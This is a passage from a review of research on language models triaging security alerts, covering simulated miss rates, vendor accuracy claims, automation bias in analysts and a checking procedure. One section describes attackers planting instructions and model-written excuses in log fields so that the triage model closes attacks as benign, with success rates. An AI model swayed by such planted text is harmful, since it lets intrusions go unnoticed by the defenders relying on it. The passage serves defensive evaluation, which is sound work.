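Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a more recent model, Gemini 4, on alerts with their evidence attached. He simulated a technology company with 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. He then added 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers responding to an outage or a nightly backup.

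The simulated company produced more than 400,000 log events a day. Conventional software combined the suspicious ones into about 85 daily alerts, and only these went to the language model. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the underlying events and information about the people and devices involved. It returned a verdict and a confidence score, and an alert closed if the model called it benign with a score of at least 0.7.

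One attack can set off several alerts, so Canale counted attack cases as well as alerts. He treated a case as lost only if the model had closed every alert in it. During the day and a half he scored, the conventional software detected 39 attack cases. Without a language model, analysts would also have received 32.7 false alarms a day.

| Model | False alarms per day | Attack cases lost (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
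| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |
| Gemini 4 with tools for further searches | 9.3 | 9 (23%) |

Without further searches, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also between 31% and 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had caught. Having several alerts in a case did little to keep the attack from being missed. Gemini 4 closed 36% of the alerts that contained evidence of an attack and lost 31% of the cases, so when it misjudged one alert in a case, it usually misjudged the others too.

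Canale's software gave the model its evidence, so poor searching can't explain these losses. He had filled the simulation with harmless activity that looked suspicious, and the attackers often used legitimate tools and accounts. Every incident in SIABench is known to be an attack, so Canale's result is a better guide to triage, where the hard part is often deciding whether odd behaviour has an innocent explanation.

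Context did help. When Canale removed the tables that link people to their devices and accounts, the share of all simulated attacks that reached analysts through flash-lite fell from 30% to 21%, with no reduction in false alarms. No answer cited an event missing from the supplied material, so a check that every cited record exists would have passed all the wrong closures.

Some attackers will also try to influence the verdict. Canale first inserted crude instructions, such as a request to classify the activity as benign, into log fields that an attacker can write to. These changed the outcome of one case with flash-lite and none with Gemini 4. He then had another model write plausible excuses and revise them after each verdict. One excuse presented a debugging command as an approved emergency repair. Among the attacks that flash-lite had not already closed without the excuses, 22% were closed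 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. With Gemini 4, the figure was 17% on the first attempt and did not rise after three more.

The simulation injected about 49 attacks a day into a company of 200 people, far more than a real SOC would see, and more than half of the alerts the model judged came from attacks. Canale designed both the simulation and the detection system, and the triage comparison covers a single run. With only 39 cases, chance alone could put Gemini 4's true loss rate anywhere between about 19% and 46%, and the difference between 12 losses and 17 is too small to show that Gemini 4 is the safer model. Canale ran Gemini 4 at a low reasoning setting. A later version of his system, which uses fixed rules to limit which alerts the model may close, lost far fewer attacks.

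### Why accuracy can look high

Vendors and researchers often report accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. The results for Direct-Prompt on ALERT-BENCH show that accuracy can be a poor measure of missed attacks.

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 134 | 91 | 225 |
| Benign alerts | 1 | 1,021 | 1,022 |
| Total | 135 | 1,112 | 1,247 |

The tool correctly classified 1,155 of 1,247 alerts (134 attacks and 1,021 benign alerts), an accuracy of 92.6%, but it missed 40.4% of the attacks. Accuracy was high despite these misses because 82% of the alerts in the sample were benign. A program that dismissed every alert would have been 82% accurate.

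Attacks are far rarer in practice, at about one alert in 10,000 in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite. The next table changes only how common attacks are, and assumes that Direct-Prompt still misses 40.4% of attack alerts and escalates 1 in 1,022 benign alerts.

| Attacks among all alerts | Accuracy | Attacks missed | Share of escalations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (ALERT-BENCH) | 92.6% | 40% | 99% |
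| 1% | 99.5% | 40% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 40% | 38% |
| 0.01% (the large SOC) | 99.9% | 40% | 6% |

In the last row, a million alerts would include 100 from attacks. The tool would catch 60 of these and miss 40. It would also wrongly escalate about 980 of the 999,900 benign alerts, or roughly one in a thousand. Analysts would therefore receive about 1,040 escalations, of which about 94% would be false. Almost all escalations in the benchmark were correct, even though the tool's error rates were the same, because attacks made up a much larger share of the alerts.

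Meanwhile, accuracy rises to 99.9%. A program that dismissed every alert would be 99.99% accurate but would catch no threats. When real threats are this rare, a tool can become more accurate by flagging fewer alerts.

The 6% is a rough estimate because it depends on a single false alarm among 1,022 benign alerts, and a few more false alarms, or none, would have changed it greatly. Allowing for chance, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Even 26% is far below the benchmark's 99%, so the main point still holds. The estimate also depends on the error rates staying the same in another SOC, where the kinds of alerts would differ.

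Missed attacks are very hard to find at this base rate. In the same example, the tool closes almost a million alerts, and 40 of them are attacks, or about one in 25,000. A reviewer who checked 100 random closures a day would come across a missed attack about once every eight months. The tool could therefore miss two in five attack alerts and still pass months of spot checks.

An enterprise with 3,000 alerts a day, the load Fuchs gives, would have about 110 attack alerts a year at the same rate. The tool would close 44 of them. Even if the 44 came from only one or two intrusions, few SOCs would accept that.

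### What 99.7% agreement means

Vendors sometimes report agreement with human analysts instead of accuracy. In the summer of 2026, Stellar Cyber, which sells a SOC platform, announced that its Auto Triage tool had reached the same verdict as analysts 99.7% of the time. The figure came from 124 days of customer trials covering 138,475 alerts. According to the company, the tool closed 64% of the alerts as false positives, escalated 15% and marked the rest as informational.

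The counts don't fit this description. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* reports that the tool closed 8,047 alerts, or 64% of its verdicts, and escalated 1,875. The closures imply a total of about 12,600 verdicts, and the escalations imply 12,500 if they were 15% of the total. These totals roughly agree, but they are only about 9% of the 138,475 alerts. Closing 64% of all the alerts would have meant about 88,600 closures.

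A default setting might explain the gap. According to Stellar Cyber's product documentation, *Alert Auto Triage*, the platform automatically analyses only cases with a severity score of 75 or more, up to a fixed maximum. The trials may have worked the same way, with the tool giving a verdict on far fewer than the 138,475 alerts. The announcement does not mention this. It matters because a result for the most severe cases might not hold for the ordinary alerts that make up most of a tier 1 analyst's queue.

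One of the announcement's headings is also loosely worded: "64% of False Positives closed; 15% of True Positives escalated". Taken literally, it means the tool failed to escalate 85% of the real threats, which the company can't have intended. The text beneath the heading gives the same figures as percentages of all alerts.

It is also unclear who produced the results. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* reproduces the release, which calls the study independent and says that customers submitted the end-of-trial reports it was based on. The other Help Net Security article says that customers received those reports. If Stellar Cyber wrote the reports and sent them to customers, it would be hard to call the study independent.

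Taken at face value, 99.7% agreement would be an excellent result. It leaves about 38 disagreements in about 12,500 verdicts. Even if all 38 were attacks that the analysts recognised and the tool dismissed, the tool would have missed only about 2% of the real threats, assuming that the 1,875 escalations were sound. Of the approaches compared in ALERT-BENCH, only AIDA came near that.

The weak point is using analysts' verdicts as the correct answers. In ALERT-BENCH and Canale's simulation, the researchers knew which events belonged to attacks because they had the attack records. Nobody has such records in a customer's SOC. If the tool and the analyst both mistake an intruder for an administrator, the case counts as agreement, so the attacks that both miss, which matter most, raise the tool's score.

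The analysts may not have judged the alerts independently either. Stellar Cyber's documentation describes a tool that classifies alerts first and then lets analysts confirm or override its verdict. If each confirmation counted as agreement, an analyst who clicked "confirm" without opening the records would have added to the 99.7%. The announcement doesn't specify how agreement was measured. In a fairer test, analysts would judge a sample of alerts without seeing the tool's verdicts, and the sample would include some staged attacks so that some of the correct answers were known.

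CrowdStrike, which makes EDR software, similarly reports that its Charlotte AI triage tool agrees with its own expert analysts more than 98% of the time, and presents this as proof of accuracy. It trained the tool on millions of triage decisions, working closely with the same analysts. High agreement shows that the tool has learned to decide as they do, which may be very useful to a customer with less experienced staff. But a tool that learns from past decisions can also learn the mistakes in them, and comparing it with the same team won't reveal those mistakes.

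## Do analysts notice when the AI is wrong?

In most SOCs an analyst still makes the final decision, so a wrong AI verdict does harm only if the analyst accepts it. The best evidence on how often that happens comes from a randomised trial of an AI agent that Microsoft sells for sorting suspicious emails. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the professional analysts who saw its verdict agreed. Among analysts who judged such emails without AI, 17% made the same mistake. Studies in working SOCs are more reassuring, but none of them independently checked whether the analysts' final decisions were right.

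### The phishing triage trial

Phishing emails try to trick people into giving up a password or opening malware. Many companies ask employees to report them, and analysts then have to pick out the real attacks from a large number of harmless messages. Microsoft's agent labels each reported email malicious or harmless and writes a short explanation. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how it affects analysts' work. He recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, gave each a queue of 25 emails, and randomly assigned them to three groups:

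- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on every email and could open its explanation. The emails it called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) had the same order as the aware group but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had arranged the queue.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono added mistakes for analysts to catch. He reversed the verdict on some emails and attached an explanation that the agent had written for a similar email of the opposite kind. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the explanation for a genuine one. Each queue contained five malicious and 20 harmless emails, and one email of each kind had a reversed verdict.

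Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct, which exactly matched the agent's accuracy on the queue. Everyone could open screenshots, the full text, a list of links and captures of the linked pages. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

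The table gives the share of analysts who judged each kind of email wrongly.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong without AI | Wrong with verdict shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 18% | 12% | −6 points, not significant |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 17% | 46% | +29 points |
| Harmless | Harmless (correct) | 35% | 14% | −21 points |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% | +6 points, not significant |

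Verdicts of "harmless" strongly influenced analysts, preventing many false alarms when they were right and causing many missed attacks when they were wrong. Verdicts of "malicious" made much less difference, and Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept them. The trial was too small to be sure of this. Allowing for chance, a wrong "malicious" verdict could have raised the error rate by as much as 25 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 13. The emails that received these wrong verdicts were also hard to judge, since almost half the control group called them malicious without any prompting.

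Analysts had some reason to trust the harmless verdicts. They had read that 95% of them were correct, and the control group wrongly flagged about a third of the ordinary harmless emails. Across the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, analysts in the aware group each raised on average about four fewer false alarms than those in the control group, but missed 0.29 more attacks. That is a good trade unless a missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms, and many SOCs would put the harm far higher.

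The order of the emails may explain part of the 29 points. Analysts in the aware group saw the five flagged emails first. The wrongly cleared email came later, among 19 harmless ones, and their attention may have slipped by then. The blind group saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. But Bono's breakdown of errors covers only the aware and control groups.

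### What the agent improved

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures are based on the assumptions that the agent makes no mistakes and that software closes the emails the agent labels harmless before any analyst sees them.

The gains were smaller under less favourable assumptions. When the agent had 80% precision and recall and a fifth of the emails were malicious, analysts found 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute. At the same agent accuracy, the analysts' precision still rose from 0.42 to 0.88. Their recall was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

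Bono attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain in speed to analysts having fewer emails to read, and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. When analysts worked through all 25 emails, the aware group took about 50 minutes and the control group about 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds per email, but its figures are consistent only if they are minutes for the whole queue.) The aware group spent longer on each malicious email, 2.8 minutes against 1.9, so the verdicts seem to have shifted analysts' attention towards those emails without saving much time overall.

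### How far the trial applies

Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in the reported gains, although the finding about missed attacks reflects poorly on the product. The planted errors are a more serious limitation. Bono planted them on emails that the agent had recognised as malicious, whereas an agent's real mistakes probably tend to involve malicious emails that look harmless to people too. The planted errors would therefore be easier to catch than real ones. On the other hand, a borrowed explanation may have fitted the email so well that it was no easier to doubt than a real one.

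The analysts were also using the agent for the first time, and each saw only one email that it had wrongly cleared. After months of mostly correct verdicts, they could become less careful or learn where the agent tends to fail.

The trial covered only email, where all the evidence was in one folder. To check an alert from the accounts laptop, an analyst might have to search the EDR, the SIEM and the device register. The extra work could make her more willing to accept the AI's answer, but no trial has measured this.

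### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models use the results of security scanners, summarises the research on people. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine failed to flag. In triage, a false "harmless" verdict can produce both, because the analyst closes the alert as advised and stops looking for the attack.

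Evidence from other fields is mixed on how strongly automation bias affects experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had little reason to check the AI carefully. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Researchers did find bias among such experts in other studies, but the evidence was much weaker.

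The phishing trial suggests that expertise is not enough to protect analysts from AI errors. Its participants were professional analysts doing a realistic task, and they earned more for catching attacks. They also earned more for working quickly, which may have discouraged checking, but the general effect of time pressure is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes conflicting results for both time pressure and inexperience.

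There is stronger evidence that people leave AI errors uncorrected partly because checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In a SOC, an analyst can accept the name in a summary without effort, but checking who had the laptop's network address at 14:02 may take two more searches.

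### Why a fluent summary may make it worse

A conventional detection tool might give an analyst a severity score and leave her to find out what happened. A language model also explains what happened. If one fact is wrong, the model can still write a coherent explanation around it, so an analyst looking for contradictions may find none.

A clear summary may also make an analyst feel that she has already investigated. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office and other knowledge work in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood the subject well but learned the least. The same could happen with alerts, but this is an inference, since none of the SOC studies compared analysts' errors with and without a fluent summary. The phishing trial doesn't settle the question either, because the verdict appeared on the main screen and the explanation was in a separate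 file, so some analysts may have accepted the verdict without reading the reasons.

Experiments with novices show that the wording of an AI's advice affects whether people follow it. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people judge emails and 24 judge records of network traffic. Participants worked without help either first or last, and otherwise in conversation with a language model. None of those who judged network traffic was a professional analyst. In the email task, participants were significantly more likely to follow the model's advice when it sounded definite, for example "This is a phishing email".

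In three email cases and five network cases, participants gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. The network figure is high given that GPT-4 gave a wrong answer in only about six of the 48 network sessions. The model helped more often than this, with participants correcting 14 wrong answers in each task after seeing its advice. They also ignored correct advice in eight email cases and six network cases, so making users more sceptical would risk more of these errors. The email task used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and both models are now old. Newer models will make different mistakes, but people may still respond similarly to a confident tone.

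### What analysts do in working SOCs

The field study with the most analysts is *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems. According to Ndichu and colleagues, 31% of the questions were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2025), said in a news release about the study that only 4% asked for a direct answer, as in "is this malicious?"

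These analysts evidently preferred help with the evidence to a ready-made verdict, but that doesn't show that they noticed mistakes. If GPT-4 wrongly described a PowerShell command as harmless, an analyst could make a bad decision without asking for a verdict. Singh and colleagues studied the analysts' questions but did not evaluate GPT-4's answers. The analysts were also volunteers, and the model had no access to the SOC's systems. Unlike an analyst who opens an alert to find a finished summary and verdict, they had to choose what to ask about and paste in the material themselves.

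*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* draws on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance on AI as the most serious of five risks, ahead of hallucination. A few admitted they did not always check the output. They blamed inexperience, habit, heavy workloads, tiredness, and explanations that sound logical even when wrong. Some also felt less responsible for a decision they shared with an AI.

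One SOC manager predicted that people would skip a review because the tool had been working well, then keep skipping reviews until the AI was making most of the decisions without anyone noticing. The manager had not seen this happen. Interviews can't measure how often analysts miss errors, because analysts can't report errors they never noticed, and some may overstate how carefully they check.

The university study by Banstola and colleagues comes closer, because it compares the AI assistant's drafts with the reports that analysts filed. Analysts reused at least some of the assistant's text on 91% of the 108 tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. Readers can work out which verdicts the analysts changed from the published counts.

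| Assistant's verdict | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts disagreed with the assistant fairly often, but they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. The phishing trial showed the same pattern, with analysts giving the most weight to verdicts of "harmless". All 38 verdicts may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but without an independent check we can't tell from this table whether any attacks were missed.

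Banstola and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the changed verdicts and the invented web address that one analyst caught ease the concern that analysts trust AI too readily. The changes show that analysts were reading the drafts, but nobody knows how many errors they missed. On 91 tickets, the analyst sent no further message after asking for the investigation. SOC managers had also given access only to more experienced analysts, partly because they were less likely to overlook wrong information, so results for new staff could be worse.

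For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months building AI tools with analysts in a multinational company's SOC. An early tool for writing SIEM queries filled some fields with generic or invented values because it couldn't read the alert. Analysts complained about the results, and use of the tool grew after the researchers added a box for log data and examples from the analysts' own work. Analysts can fairly easily spot a made-up value in a query when they know which account they meant to search for, but a false detail in a long summary is harder to recognise. The researchers tracked adoption and did not count the errors analysts caught.

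### Hiding the verdict at first

One proposed remedy is to have the analyst record her own view before seeing the AI's. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think before accepting an answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Singh and colleagues add that delaying the AI's output can lead people to ignore good advice.

None of the SOC studies had analysts record their own view before seeing the AI's. The control group in the phishing trial gives some idea of what those first views would look like. Without a verdict, analysts missed far fewer of the emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, but they also raised more false alarms. Recording a view first would achieve little if analysts gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed as readily as some of the novices did.

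Hiding the verdict may also require hiding the summary. A sentence such as "PowerShell ran a routine update on the accounts laptop" reveals the verdict without using the word "benign". To keep the analyst's judgement independent, the tool would have to show only the alert and the records it had retrieved. That takes more of the analyst's time, which matters in a SOC with thousands of alerts a day.

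### Showing the evidence first

A less demanding option is to show everything at once but put the records above the verdict. Singh and colleagues recommend giving evidence priority over recommendations in investigations, based on what the eSentire analysts asked for, but they did not test how this affects errors. The phishing trial showed the verdict on the main screen and put the evidence behind a link, and it had no group that saw the evidence first.

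Banstola and colleagues came closest to a field test when they changed how their assistant presented its evidence. At first it reported lookup results as text. Analysts were reluctant to rely on them, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source page, which the language model could not have written. Analysts used the assistant on three tickets in the four weeks before the change and on 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the study, although the researchers had also improved the report layout by then.

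The screenshots made the evidence easier to check, but the study measured use, not how many errors analysts caught. A screenshot also proves only that a page exists, so it would not have revealed the assistant's mix-up over the malware page on VirusTotal.

Reading a model's explanation is a poor substitute for checking the records. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Many practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* wanted to see reasons and sources, but one analyst warned that citations are not always reliable, and an engineer had seen models give sound reasoning for wrong answers. An explanation is therefore most useful when each statement links directly to a short, readable record.

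### Displaying confidence

Analysts could use a confidence score to decide which verdicts need more attention, provided that verdicts with high scores are more likely to be correct. If they aren't, the score could mislead analysts, since people in the novice experiments followed definite wording even when it was wrong.

Bono's phishing trial tested only a general notice about the agent's accuracy. Analysts knew that about one in 20 "harmless" verdicts would be wrong, and almost half still missed the wrong one in their queue. The notice didn't show which email had the wrong verdict, and its 95% figure may have encouraged analysts to accept that verdict. The trial had no group that saw the verdicts without the notice, so the notice's effect is unknown.

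Separate scores for each alert remain largely untested with analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a way to display confidence that accounts for the greater harm of missed attacks, but its results come from simulations. A study with 40 students and practitioners is still at the planning stage.

Analysts may also remove the assistant's warnings of uncertainty before anyone else sees them. In the university SOC, analysts deleted these warnings from 26 tickets and closed the tickets as benign. Many of these decisions were based on sound local knowledge, but a colleague reading one of the tickets later would not know that the assistant had marked the evidence as inconclusive.

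## What should an analyst check before escalating?

An analyst with a few minutes per alert can't check every statement in an AI summary, but she can check the ones that would change her decision, starting where an error is likely, serious and quick to find. No study has tested the whole procedure below on analysts. Experiments support some of its steps, published guidance supports others, and the rest follow only from reasoning about how AI enrichment fails.

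| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the raw alert before the AI summary | Experiments on related tasks |
| 2. Split the summary into separate claims | Reasoning |
| 3. Mark the claims that would change the decision | Reasoning |
| 4. Open the source record for each marked claim | Guidance and a field study |
| 5. Confirm the machine, user, process and time | Guidance |
| 6. Check the date and origin of outside intelligence | Guidance |
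| 7. Rerun the decisive search independently | Experiments on AI tools, and guidance |
| 8. Look for the best innocent explanation | Guidance |
| 9. Ask the system's owner about local facts | Interviews and a field study |
| 10. Decide, and correct the text | Guidance for the decision, reasoning for the correction |

Most of the guidance comes from NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a general guide by the US standards institute. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, add a checklist for SOC reports, built from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Both describe what experienced people consider good practice, without measuring whether it prevents wrong decisions. Applying the checklist also takes judgement. When two experienced reviewers scored ten real reports, they agreed on only a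 little over 60% of the items.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, and separate from the earlier example of the accounts laptop. At 14:07 UTC, EDR software flags an encoded PowerShell command on a laptop in the finance department. Encoding turns a command into a string of letters and digits. Administrators use it to avoid trouble with spaces and quotation marks, and attackers use it to hide what a command does. By 14:35 the AI tool has added this summary:

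> Microsoft Word started an encoded PowerShell command on a finance laptop, which then contacted a known command-and-control server. Three other hosts are affected. There is no lateral movement. This is probably ransomware. The recommended response is to isolate all four machines and escalate.

A command-and-control server is a machine attackers use to send instructions to infected computers. Hosts are machines on the network, and lateral movement is when an intruder spreads from one host to another. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The analyst opens the case at 14:40.

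### Reading the raw alert first

The analyst starts with the alert record, which gives the rule, machine, account, time and command. She decodes the command with a standard tool, which takes seconds. The command downloads a script from an internet address and runs it, as intruders often do, but so do some ordinary software installers. Before opening the AI summary, she writes her own note: "A finance laptop ran a download-and-run command. What started it, and did anything follow on other machines?"

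The analyst checks the alert before reading the AI's verdict because a wrong verdict can sway the people who see it, as Bono's phishing trial showed. But the trial compared seeing a verdict with never seeing one, so it doesn't show that reading the verdict second keeps her from being swayed.

The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* is closer to this step, because participants made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. They still moved towards the AI's estimates, to a degree the researchers call moderate (an average of 0.51 on their measure of reliance), and the results suggest that time pressure strengthened the effect. Some of this movement may have been sensible, since good advice is a reason to change an estimate. Still, spending a minute on the raw alert first probably gives only partial protection against over-reliance on the AI, and less when the queue is long.

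Holding back the AI's advice can also lead people to give it too little weight. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a paper on an AI assistant for intrusion alerts, cites research suggesting that this is a particular risk with experienced analysts, who may distrust AI. The analyst's first line is therefore better as a question than as a verdict, so that she can look for an answer in the summary without having a position to defend. This suggestion is a guess. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* notes that few empirical studies have examined how the presentation of AI output affects decisions to escalate, particularly where one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

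### Splitting the summary and marking what matters

The AI's sentences combine claims that need to be checked separately. For example, "Three other hosts are affected" makes one claim about the number of hosts and another about what happened to them. The tool's search history shows that it found three hostnames that had contacted the same internet address as the laptop, and it interpreted this as meaning the hosts were "affected".

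For each claim, the analyst asks whether she would act differently if it were false. She considers whether she would escalate or close the alert, how urgently she would escalate, and what she would ask colleagues to disconnect. If "no lateral movement" is false, an intruder may already be on a server. If Word did not start PowerShell, the case may still need escalation, but tier 2 would look elsewhere for how the intruder got in. If the summary had included the laptop's model, an error there would not affect her actions, so she would not need to check it.

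Analysts already separate the evidence from the recommendation to some extent. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts deleted the assistant's recommended action from 34 of 108 tickets and recommended no action in the reports they filed. They kept most of the remaining text, with a median similarity of 94% between the draft and the filed report. However, all of these changes were towards doing less, and nobody independently checked whether they were right.

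### Which claim to check first

A simple rule can put the marked claims in order:

**priority = chance the claim is wrong × cost of the resulting mistake ÷ minutes to check**

The numbers below are invented, like the case. Cost is in points, with 100 for failing to notice an intruder on a server.

| Claim | Chance wrong | Cost | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The address is a known command-and-control server | 30% | 20 | 1 | 6.0 |
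| There is no lateral movement | 30% | 100 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Word started PowerShell | 20% | 10 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Three other hosts are affected | 40% | 15 | 4 | 1.5 |
| This is probably ransomware | 50% | 30 | 30 | 0.5 |

For the second claim, a 30% chance of a 100-point mistake gives an expected loss of 30 points, so a six-minute check that would catch the mistake saves an expected five points per minute. The address matters much less, but checking the date of a reputation entry takes only a minute, so that check can go first.

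The ransomware label is the claim most likely to be wrong, but it comes last because testing it would take half an hour. The analyst can leave it out of the escalation untested, with no downside. The same goes for any claim that is slow to check and that nobody needs yet.

The rule is useful even with rough estimates. If the chance that the address claim is wrong were 15% instead of 30%, its priority would fall to 3.0 and the lateral-movement search would go first. Either order delays the more important check by at most a minute. Both checks would still come before checking the count of other hosts, which looks like the most alarming part of the summary. A SOC could improve the estimates by recording which kinds of claim its analysts have to correct.

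The rule has two weaknesses. First, it treats the checks as separate, but a search for lateral movement is useless if it starts from the wrong machine or time. The analyst has to confirm the machine and time first, whatever their score. Second, the rule can fail under a hard time limit. Suppose the analyst has exactly six minutes. If she checks the address first, she has time left for the Word claim and the other hosts, but not for the lateral-movement search. Those three checks together cover 14 points of expected loss, while the search alone covers 30, so she should start with the search.

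*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of the same form to shorten a language model's reasoning. The software scores each step by its influence on the answer, divides that score by the step's length, and keeps the best steps until it reaches a limit. The paper reports that this typically achieved 91% to 95% of the best possible result on chains of up to 12 steps. The test was on the model's text, so it offers no direct evidence about human checking.

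Zhao and colleagues say that triaging an alert typically takes one to five minutes, whereas the first four checks in the table would take 12 minutes. Actual times vary, and the three analysts who used the university's assistant most had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, including interruptions. On many alerts, an analyst will have time for only the first one or two checks, so their order matters.

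### Machine, user, process and time

The analyst opens the EDR's record of the PowerShell process. It confirms the laptop and the time, which every later search depends on. The same record lists the parent process (the program that started PowerShell), so she can check the Word claim with almost no extra work.

The parent of the PowerShell process was not Word but the Windows Task Scheduler, which starts programs at set times or after set events. Word did start a program on the same laptop at 14:07, but it was a small printing helper. The AI had joined two events on one machine in the same minute. To confirm the match, the analyst compares the start time as well as the process number, because Windows reuses process numbers.

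The record also shows that the command ran under the laptop's system account. The AI's summary didn't mention a user, but the alert listed a finance clerk, who was only logged in at the time. An ordinary user can't normally create a task that runs under the system account, so somebody or something with administrator rights on the laptop must have created it. Tier 2 should look for who or what did, instead of searching the clerk's email for an infected document.

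NIST recommends that responders establish the order of events and which machines were involved in each, which is much easier with good identifiers. According to Microsoft's *DeviceProcessEvents*, each process record in Defender products holds a time, a device name and a separate, unique device identifier. Names can change or appear in several forms, so the identifier is the better field to compare.

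In their checklist, Okada and colleagues likewise ask for evidence behind each observation, including its source and how the analyst obtained it. Some AI tools make this quick. The assistant in the university SOC displayed every search with its raw result, so an analyst could see which query had produced a claim. Analysts demanded raw evidence in conversation on only six tickets, although a question about the source exposed the web address that the assistant had invented. If a tool gives no source for a claim, the analyst has to find the record herself or drop the claim.

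### The date and origin of outside intelligence

The reputation entry for the address is 14 months old. One contributor listed the address after finding malware there, and nobody has reported it since. NIST recommends using up-to-date threat intelligence to analyse suspicious events but sets no age limit. A sensible limit depends on the type of entry. A rented server can pass to a new customer within days, while the hash of a malicious file always identifies the same file.

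Because the listing is old, "known command-and-control server" is too strong, though the address may still be malicious. The analyst needs better evidence about what the address is now. She searches the past 90 days of the company's own logs and finds that no machine had contacted the address before that afternoon. This makes it less likely that the address belongs to a service the company regularly uses.

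Such comparisons are apparently rare in practice. One analyst told Okada and colleagues that reports often left out what he or she most wanted from them, which was "what has changed compared to the past".

### Rerunning the decisive search

The decisive search is the one that would most change the decision if its result were wrong. In this case, it is the search behind "There is no lateral movement". The analyst opens the AI's query and finds that it covered 14:07 to 14:35, which would be right if the login records were in UTC. The company keeps them in British Summer Time, an hour ahead of UTC, so the query searched 13:07 to 13:35 UTC, a period that ended 32 minutes before PowerShell started.

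She writes a new query for 14:07 to 14:47 UTC and checks that it can find a logon she knows took place. The query returns a record that the AI's search could not have found, showing that an administrator account logged on to a file server from the laptop's network address at 14:19. She confirms in the address records that the laptop still held that address then.

Experiments by Tsegai and colleagues suggest that asking the AI whether it is sure, though quicker, is a poor substitute for checking its work. In one approach, a language model reviewed its own triage decisions in the same conversation and changed 95 of them, turning 16 wrong ones right and 79 right ones wrong. For most of these changes, the model had no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had. In another approach, the model wrote and answered checking questions, then corrected 25 wrong decisions and made 132 right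 ones wrong.

Those results concern one older model, GPT-4.1, and a review with no human involved, so they don't show how well a specific question from an analyst, such as "which time zone did you use?", would work. But they support checking new evidence rather than asking for a second opinion on the old evidence. Restarting the investigation in a new conversation, as the university's analysts did on 14 tickets, removes the earlier reasoning, but the tool could repeat an error like this one by querying the log with the same wrong times.

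NIST also recommends looking for signs of an incident on other possible targets as well as the machines already known to be involved, and warns that a superficial search can let an attacker continue unnoticed elsewhere.

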